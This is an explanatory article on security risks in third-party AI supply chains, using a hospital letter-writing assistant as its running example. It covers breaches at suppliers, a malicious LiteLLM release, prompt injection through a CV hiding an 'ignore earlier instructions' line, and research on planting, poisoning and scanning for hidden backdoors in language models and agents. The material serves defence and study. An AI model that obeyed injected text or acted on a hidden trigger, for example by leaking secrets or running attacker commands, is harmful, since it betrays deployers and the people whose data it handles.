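# Security of machine-learning systems supplied by third parties: confidentiality, integrity and availability

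## What must be kept secure when parts of an AI system come from outside?

Third-party machine-learning security is the part of computer security that deals with AI systems whose components come from several organisations. Few organisations build all of the AI they use. A bank or hospital may take a model from one company, pay a second to adapt it, and send its requests to a third, which runs the model on machines rented from a fourth. Each of these companies is a supplier, and the bank or hospital that uses the system is the deployer. The AI supply chain consists of all the suppliers and components, direct and indirect, on which the system depends. A fault anywhere in the chain can reach the deployer, including a fault at a company with which it has no contract.

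Like other software, AI systems rely on other people's code, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). They also have dependencies that ordinary programs lack, namely the people who collected and scored the data, models from other developers, and plug-ins that connect a model to outside tools.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

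Security engineers classify possible losses as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. US federal agencies take their definitions of these properties from a 2002 statute, and NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) follows each definition with a statement of what losing that property means.

Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure". Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It includes authenticity (the information comes from its stated source) and non-repudiation (the sender cannot deny having sent it). Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information", so a late answer, like a missing one, can count as a loss of availability.

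None of these definitions requires an attacker. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) lists honest mistakes alongside ransomware and malicious insiders as threats to an organisation's data. NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers only deliberate interference. The older, wider sense is more useful to a deployer, because a power failure at a supplier stops a service just as sabotage does.

The 2004 standard also defines the impact of a loss as low if its effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. An organisation rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's sensor readings need no confidentiality, but wrong or missing readings could do great harm, so integrity and availability both rate high. A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each property.

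In machine learning, confidentiality covers users' prompts, the training data, and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Weights are expensive to produce, and an attacker who has them can mount stronger attacks than one without them. Securing the training files does not fully protect their contents, because people have recovered pieces of training data only by querying the finished model.

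Integrity covers more for a machine-learning system than for a database. NIST treats it as an integrity violation when someone interferes with a system so that it misperforms against its intended objectives and produces what the attacker wants. The model's learned behaviour and outputs therefore need protection as well as its files. A model can give corrupted answers even if its weights file has not changed since training, because someone tampered with the training data beforehand or with the input afterwards.

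Availability means an acceptable response time today and continued access next year.

### How developers make and deliver a model

A model is a mathematical function f(x; w), where x is the input and w is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for values of w that make the average error small over a set of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. NIST cites an estimate that pre-training, the first and largest round of training, may need 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. No developer writes or checks that much text, so developers collect it from the internet, where other people control the pages.

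Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample answers that people have written. It changes the same weights that pre-training produced. A contractor can fine-tune a model that another company made, and whatever the model learned in the first company's training, good or bad, may remain after fine-tuning.

Inference means running the finished model on an input to get an answer, without changing the weights. The developer may run the model itself and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. Large models need expensive processors, so many customers pay an inference provider, a company that runs models for others.

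Model hubs are websites where developers upload model weights for others to download. Hugging Face is the best known. As with a public software repository, what a hub hosts may come from a large company or from a stranger.

### The six kinds of component

In joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) names six kinds of component that a vendor may have to source: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The boundaries are partly a matter of convenience. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the same guidance by New Zealand's NCSC, combines infrastructure and hardware. Separating them makes sense for a deployer, because the company that rents out the machines is rarely the one that designed the chips. The agencies offer the least guidance on these two components,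 and regard most of their risks as those of ordinary computing, with some added by the drivers and firmware of AI processors.

Two incidents in October 2026 involved several of these components at once. Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on 6 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the intruders took billing information and secrets, the keys that let people and programs into other systems. Later that month, intruders broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines, reached those machines through it, and obtained datasets. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that the second breach also affected model weights.

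The breach at Fireworks also harmed its customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the notices of three of them. Uber reported that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and that no alert went off. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. All of these accounts rest on the companies' own statements.

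The other incident concerned LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library that gives a program one interface to many model providers. On 21 October, the project's release pipeline published version 1.107.0, which stole credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the incident to a master key that reached a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) explains that staff noticed at the time and removed the file but never revoked the key. The bad version stayed on Python's public package index for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but there were probably fewer victims, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

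The table gives one failure for each component and property. The cells that name a company or product describe real losses, as does the cell about the 2024 cryptocurrency miner. Researchers have demonstrated some of the other failures, and the rest follow from how the component works.

| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A stranger with access only to the finished model extracts personal records from its training data | An attacker buys a lapsed web domain on a dataset's download list and puts false content there | Poisoned examples leave the trained model too inaccurate to use |
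| Models | Intruders at a hosting company copy a customer's weights | A downloaded model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in the input | Inputs that demand unusually heavy computation slow the answers for everyone |
| Software | LiteLLM 1.107.0 sends its users' passwords and keys to an attacker | LiteLLM's own release pipeline publishes altered code under the project's name | A tampered AI library installs a cryptocurrency miner, which uses up computing capacity |
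| Infrastructure | Intruders reach Fireworks's development machines through its cloud host and obtain datasets | Someone with access to rented storage replaces the approved weights with another file | The data centre that runs the model loses power |
| Hardware | Electromagnetic signals from a chip reveal the weights of a simple neural network | Malicious firmware alters a processor's calculations | A faulty driver update disables the processors |
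| Third-party services | Notion users' chat transcripts leak through Fireworks | Credentials in Cursor's records at Fireworks lead to a tampered extension | The provider closes the customer's account |

A loss in one cell often causes a loss in another. In Cursor's case, a disclosure at a service provider led to altered software on Cursor's own marketplace. Stolen keys make this easy, so a breach that exposes only secrets such as keys can be worse than one that exposes a lot of text.

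### Where models differ from ordinary software

A reviewer with enough time and the source code can search a conventional program for the instruction that does the harm. This isn't possible with a model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can reliably work out from them what it will do with every input. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's restrictions, and that people discover them only by trying. Tests can show that a fault exists, but they only sample a model's behaviour, so a clean result gives little evidence about inputs that nobody tried. Those inputs may include the trigger for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present.

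NIST contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Their defences are supported only by experiments, and a new attack may defeat them. Research into understanding a model's internal mechanisms may narrow the gap, and NIST lists it among the proposed ways to find backdoors. For now, a buyer can confirm that a weights file is the one the supplier published, but that check does not reveal what behaviour the model acquired in training.

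The other difference is in how a language model receives instructions. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the old telephone network, in which control signals travelled on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. A language model still receives everything through one channel, with the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the system fetches combined into a single run of text. An attacker who can write part of that text can try to insert an instruction, a technique called prompt injection.

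*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. SQL injection is a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. NIST calls prompt injection and SQL injection similar, and they have the same origin. But database engineers can prevent SQL injection by submitting a query in a way that never lets the engine treat the user's text as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because internally they make no distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token.

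If he is right, it makes sense to limit what a deceived model can do. He endorses the rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. The rule matters more as the number of suppliers grows, because text from any outside source could contain instructions to the model.

### A hospital's letter-writing assistant

In a hypothetical but typical case, a hospital wants software that drafts letters to patients and their family doctors. It chooses an open-weight model and pays a contractor to fine-tune it on past letters. An inference provider runs the fine-tuned model on machines rented from a cloud company. The hospital's program connects to the provider through an open-source gateway library.

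When a doctor asks for a letter, the program combines the request with notes from the patient's record. The gateway adds the key that identifies the hospital as a paying customer and forwards everything to the provider. The model generates a draft there, which returns by the same route for the doctor to check. Because the text includes medical notes, the whole system takes the confidentiality rating of those notes, even if its other contents are less sensitive. A referral from another clinic may also contain hidden instructions for the model, so outsiders who only supply documents can try to influence a draft.

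The model's developer sees none of this, because the downloaded weights run elsewhere and need no connection to the developer. The developer shaped the model's behaviour before release, and flaws or backdoors from that stage can persist through fine-tuning. Once the hospital's contractor has a copy, the developer cannot alter it or switch it off, and can only stop issuing improved versions.

The contractor sees the letters it trains on, which contain real patients' details unless the hospital removes them first. It can change anything the model has learned, and it may also choose the base model and the training software. Its power to stop the service depends on whether the hospital holds its own copy of the fine-tuned weights and the records needed to repeat the fine-tuning.

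The inference provider has most of the day-to-day control. In an ordinary set-up it holds the weights and can read every prompt and draft, and it may keep them in logs. It can alter the standing instructions, edit the answers or run a cheaper model in place of the agreed one, and the hospital would see only the text that comes back. An outage, a billing dispute or the provider's insolvency can also end the service within minutes.

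The provider rents its machines from a cloud company, with which the hospital has no contract. Whoever controls the physical machines can in principle read their memory and disks and replace the files on them, though access rules and encryption restrict this in practice. If the cloud fails, so does the provider, along with any backup provider that rents from the same company. The October break-in was at Fireworks's cloud host, a company that many of Fireworks's customers had probably never heard of.

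The gateway's maintainers normally see none of the requests or replies, because the hospital runs their code on its own server. But each new release runs with whatever permissions the hospital has given the gateway. It can read or rewrite every request and reply, and a broken release can halt them all. A malicious release can also reach beyond the gateway. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes code that started with every Python program on the machine, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. It gathered cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. At the hospital, such a release could expose systems unrelated to the letters, through a component supplied free and without a contract.

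## Can whoever trains a model hide behaviour in it?

Whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it. Researchers have done so in image classifiers, language models and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In the hospital example, the developer of the open-weight model and the contractor that fine-tunes it could each plant a backdoor, and the letters could still look normal in every test the hospital runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. This is only modest reassurance, because available detection methods miss many of the backdoors that researchers have planted.

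### What a backdoor is and why tests miss it

Let f be the model an honest supplier would have delivered, and g the altered model. On ordinary inputs, g(x) = f(x) almost always. On inputs that contain the trigger, g(x) differs from f(x) and is an output the attacker chose. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, so for these models "equal" means that g gives each possible answer about as often as f does.

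A buyer usually accepts a model if it scores well on examples kept back from training. Those examples do not contain the trigger, so g passes whenever f would. More testing of the same kind hardly helps. If the trigger is a string of eight characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols, there are 64⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, possible strings. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about a 4 in a billion chance of finding the trigger. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take almost 9,000 years. A real tester also would not know the trigger's length, or whether it was a string rather than, say, a topic, a date or a sticker in a photograph.

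The sum is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only the exact string as a working trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often work as well, and that in some models a single token is enough. This makes a systematic search for triggers easier, but standard benchmarks do not include one. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the triggers set off hidden behaviour in more than 94% of attempts in every configuration, while the altered models lost less than 1% of their score on a common test of conversation.

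### The dishonest trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the threat from outsourced training. A customer sends training data and the design of a neural network to a trainer, who returns the weights. The customer accepts the weights if they are accurate enough on private test examples. The trainer can do anything during training, including adding false examples or setting weights by hand, as long as the result fits the customer's design.

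The main experiment in BadNets used 8,612 images of American traffic signs, which a network had to sort into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers added falsely labelled copies of the images bearing one of three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. Depending on the sticker, the networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer would have had little reason to reject the altered networks. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

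A backdoor can survive when a customer retrains a downloaded model for a different job. "BadNets" tested this by taking a backdoored network trained on American road signs and retraining its last layers on clean images of Swedish ones. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one built from a model without a backdoor. When the signs bore the sticker that triggers the backdoor, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. Retraining had weakened the backdoor, so the sticker caused extra errors but no longer reliably switched one sign to another. The backdoor survived because the earlier layers, which were not retrained, still contained neurons that responded only to the sticker. A strengthened version cut accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%, but it also cut accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which an attentive customer might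 notice.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

For several years after BadNets, some researchers published detectors and others published backdoors that evaded them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) then proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it take any application and reverse the model's decision by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It could sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's model from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running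 time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible key.

The strength of this guarantee depends on what the inspector can see. Black-box undetectability holds against an inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers, while white-box undetectability holds even against one who has the complete model, including every weight.

The black-box result relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key with which anyone can check the signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures. The dishonest trainer treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and adds a small circuit to the honest model to check the signature. The circuit replaces the honest model's answer only if the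 signature is valid, which practically never happens by chance. To activate the backdoor for a loan applicant, the company signs the main part of the application and writes the signature into digits that nobody examines.

Anyone who found an input on which the honest and altered models disagree would therefore have forged a signature. The construction works for every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on them. An inspector who reads the weights still cannot find a working trigger, but may notice the checking circuit because it is not disguised.

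Goldwasser and colleagues obtained the white-box result for a narrower class of model, a network with one hidden layer whose decision is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws vectors that look just as random but have a hidden regularity tied to a secret vector. Adding the secret vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Telling the two kinds of vector apart would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The trainer can otherwise run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so even a mathematical proof that the training ran correctly gives no protection unless it also covers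 the source of the random numbers.

The theorem rules out a universal detector, but some backdoors may still be detectable. The white-box proof does not extend to large language models, whose developers adjust all the layers through long training. Anyone who sees an input before and after the white-box backdoor is activated can also subtract one version from the other to obtain the key. The signature version does not have this weakness, but the 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor could avoid it and also be undetectable in the white-box setting.

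The paper also proved that further training by the customer is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. For any network, there is another with one more layer that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not change. A customer would presumably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can choose a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. The probability that all three answers are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program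 is always wrong when given x and y directly.

The same idea can protect a model if the correct answers follow a pattern that connects one input to many others. The defender queries the model at random points, where a trigger is unlikely to appear, and uses the answers to work out the correct one for the input of interest. The 2024 proofs cover cases where the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, which includes small decision trees. The defender doesn't need access to the weights or have to trust the trainer. An older technique, randomised smoothing, averages the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input. It fails if the trainer has corrupted the answers to all the inputs near a chosen one. Nobody has shown that a task such as writing medical letters has the structure that the random-query method requires, and Goldwasser and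 colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### The honest trainer with poisoned data

A backdoor can also enter through data poisoning, even if the company that trains the model is honest. The attacker controls some of the training examples but not the algorithm or the weights. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on far more text.

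Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all those with 7 billion or 13 billion weights, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the others on half or double that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document contained the opening of a normal text, then a trigger, then a run of gibberish. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

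The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 corresponds to visibly damaged text, and the triggers caused rises of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-weight model. An attacker on the open web may be able to supply far more. The researchers cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, equal to about 0.27% of one widely used training set.

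Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team trained an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A few bad records could therefore have as much effect among a hospital's many thousands of letters as in a small collection.

However, producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and not very useful to an attacker. The study also did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a separate experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

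Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They poisoned only the pre-training text, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued a harmful command that would run the attacker's software. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if any of 32 attempts produced the command. In a model with 4 billion weights, a trigger that could occur naturally in the user's own system succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% at the end. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant, the final figure was 10.5%. On a standard set of clean prompts, the models never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of unpoisoned models.

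These agents needed more poisoned data than the gibberish models. In the main experiments, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens were poisoned, over 200 times the volume of Souly's 250 documents. At 0.0005%, which is close to Souly's volume, the largest model still responded to the trigger some of the time.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable after post-training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in a model with 600 million weights to 92.7% in one with 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite trend, with about 40% of the poison's effect surviving fine-tuning in a model with 65 million weights but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That study planted a general preference for one name over another, with no trigger. The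 results may differ because clean fine-tuning corrects a bias that affects everyday answers more easily than a rule whose trigger never appears during fine-tuning, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Hidden behaviour in agents and in the files around a model

A trigger can be the setting in which a model runs, rather than something a user types. Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, altered an open-weight model so that it behaved normally in plain chat but disclosed a secret from its surroundings when it ran as an agent with tools. Explicit instructions against this failed in all 20 trials. Safer file formats store only numbers, which prevents malicious code from running when a model file is loaded, but here the numbers themselves produced the harmful behaviour when the model ran. A buyer who tests such a model only in a chat window will see nothing wrong, which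 is a reason to test it with the same tools and permissions it will have in use.

An attacker can also hide behaviour outside the weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split it between two files that often accompany a model: a wrapper, which prepares prompts and formats answers, and a settings file. The altered output appeared only when the two matching files ran together, so an inspector who checked each separately could miss it. The attack worked in fifteen deployments of language and image models, both open and closed. But it changed answers only after the model had generated them, and the attacker had to get a secret value into the running system. Even so, a check of the weights alone would have missed it, and a wrapper and its settings may come from different suppliers.

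### Scanning for backdoors

The right defence depends on the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists provenance records and scans for poisoned data as defences against people who can influence training data, and scans of fine-tuned components and repeated safety tests as defences against people who supply those components. A deployer that downloads a finished model usually has no access to the training data, so it can inspect only the model.

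Microsoft's scanner looks for backdoors using the model's weights, without needing to know the trigger. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format to draw some of them out. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper on the method, reports that this can often recover a complete example, including the trigger. The scanner then tests whether fragments of the recovered text draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable, as a real trigger does. Because inexact triggers often work, the scanner does not need to recover the whole string.

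*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner tested by Microsoft detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion weights and says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. The scanner cannot examine a model that the supplier offers only over the internet.

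Other researchers have found models that reveal much less. *TARE* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor always worked and found no trace of the planted text in 300,000 samples. Those samples began with short random text instead of chat markers, so this did not directly test Microsoft's method. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 free samples was related to it. A scanner that depends on leaked examples can work only if the model has memorised the attacker's poisoned data and will repeat it.

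A buyer that has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning that has no separate trigger, where the planted content appears whenever the model performs a certain task, such as writing verse. Methods that try to reconstruct a trigger therefore do not directly apply. The proposed audit compares the fine-tuned model with its base on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that recur in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never occur in the base model's. The audit detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones across 216 poisoned models, and it raised few false alarms on clean models.

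This method suits a hospital that distrusts the data its contractor used for fine-tuning. It assumes that the attacker could only add fine-tuning examples and that the poisoned task is on the inspector's list. It would miss a fault already present in the base model, because it discards anything that both the base and fine-tuned models produce.

A buyer can also look for backdoors by comparing weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and uses clean models to set the threshold for an alarm. The test flagged every backdoor in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with smaller steps than the others. A correction removed both false alarms. For one family of models, however, the threshold was set from only one clean model, and an ordinary buyer may have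 no comparable clean models. Without such models for reference, a scanner can raise many false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models in an initial test but also flagged all five clean ones.

Detecting that a model has hidden behaviour does not reveal what that behaviour is. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared methods on a shared set of attacks, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoor itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier task, in which they already knew the harmful action and had to find what triggered it. Their tools worked on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones. A buyer whose scan flags a model may therefore have to reject it without learning what was wrong with it.

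### Retraining the model or limiting its powers

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, as the Swedish traffic-sign and language-switching experiments showed, but Hu and colleagues' agents kept their backdoors almost intact through three stages of clean training. Ordinary retraining works only if the attacker has not prepared for it. The buyer also cannot easily confirm that the backdoor has gone, because testing for it requires the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* reports that existing safety training largely fails against backdoors, and proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

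Limiting a model's privileges, which David C recommends against prompt injection, also works against backdoors and does not require knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends read-only access, backups that nobody can alter, and a separate program that refuses bulk deletions. An attempt to trigger the backdoor would then fail and leave evidence. Haryati and Zychlinski suggest countering leaks of secrets with decoy secrets that raise an alarm when they appear outside the system, records of outgoing network queries, and a short list of permitted destinations. These controls must operate outside the model so that its output cannot switch them off.

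Restricting a model's permissions prevents harm only if the harm requires an action that the deployer can block. The loan model in the 2022 paper needs no special permission to do damage, because its job is to approve loans. Even if the hospital limits its assistant's access to the notes for one letter, a backdoor could still change a dose in the draft. The remaining safeguard is the doctor's check of the letter against the record.

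## How are downloaded models and AI software tampered with, and what do signatures prove?

An attacker who had no part in training a model can still tamper with its files or with the software that loads and runs it. A learned backdoor changes the model's answers, whereas malicious code in a file or library can take over the computer, with all the permissions of the person or program that ran it. The hospital faces this risk when its contractor downloads the open-weight model and each time it updates the gateway library.

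### Model files that run code

To save a model, a program has to turn the objects in its memory into bytes. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter, which rebuilds the saved objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the instructions that create the risk. Some fetch a function from the Python libraries on the user's machine, some run that function with arguments taken from the file, and others alter existing objects. Legitimate files use these instructions to rebuild the layers of a neural network, but an attacker can use them to run any command that the user could run. The commands run while the model is loading, before a buyer can test its answers.

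Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources, but developers still publish models in this format. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based model files, 9,544 in total. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

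The safetensors format removes this risk by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file contains a header, which lists the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, and then the weights. A program that loads the file only has to copy numbers into memory.

But besides the weights, a program needs the network's design, any unusual layers, and the code that prepares inputs. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing only the weights shifts trust to these other parts, which developers must distribute separately. Some are Python files in the same repository, and if a user agrees to run them, they could execute malicious code, just as a pickle file could. Safetensors also doesn't protect against hidden behaviour that the model has learned.

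Software that loads a model can have flaws even when the model's format is considered safe. Digregorio and colleagues describe a flaw discovered in early 2025 in Keras, a popular machine-learning library. A model in Keras's supposedly safe format could run an attacker's code when loaded, even with the library's "safe mode" switched on. Hugging Face added a security company's detection rules for the flaw, but weeks later other scanners on the site still did not flag files that exploited it.

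### What scanners catch and what they miss

Most scanners read a model file without loading it and look for functions that an attacker might use. This causes false alarms because benign models use some of the same functions. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle-based models. The table gives false alarms and misses as percentages of the files that each scanner could read.

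| Scanner | Files read | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed none of the malicious files that it could read in the test, but it could not read seven others. Those seven were packed in ways that machine-learning software can open but the three older scanners could not. PickleScan's score for misses leaves out unread files and would be worse if they counted. A deployer should therefore treat a scanner's failure to read a file as a reason to reject it.

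False alarms matter more in practice, where malicious files are much rarer than in the test set. If one file in a thousand were malicious, only about one in 290 of PickleScan's alarms would be genuine, compared with about one in eight of DITTO's. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 pickle files in the survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and judged them all benign. People who see many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

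DITTO does better because it looks at how a file uses a suspicious function. It traces the loading instructions without running the risky ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they fit ordinary loading. The table shows results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the choice of language model makes a large difference. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that would have done no real harm, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it classified every file correctly. A deployer that uses a hosted language model adds another supplier. The inspected file could also contain text meant to mislead the model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

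A restricted loader runs only functions on an approved list, so it prevents harm without having to recognise an attack. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, includes one. However, some benign models need functions that are not on the list. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that creates a separate policy for each model, blocked 51 of 252 benign models from loading.

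Digregorio and colleagues run the model and watch what it does to the computer. Loading a model normally involves a few predictable actions, such as reading certain files, so an attempt to start another program or contact a server stands out. Their tool raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It also detected all 31 demonstration attacks, including some that acted only after loading, when the model was already answering requests. The evidence that it detects attacks is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it avoids false alarms. The tool detects only attacks on the computer, so it would miss a model that gave wrong answers.

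### How flagged models spread

A warning on a model's page does not reach the programs that already use the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for uses of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. Code in 5,040 GitHub repositories referred to 3,757 of them. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of them into 419 new models. One flagged text classifier appeared in 449 repositories and had 24 fine-tuned versions, of which only four had moved to the safetensors format.

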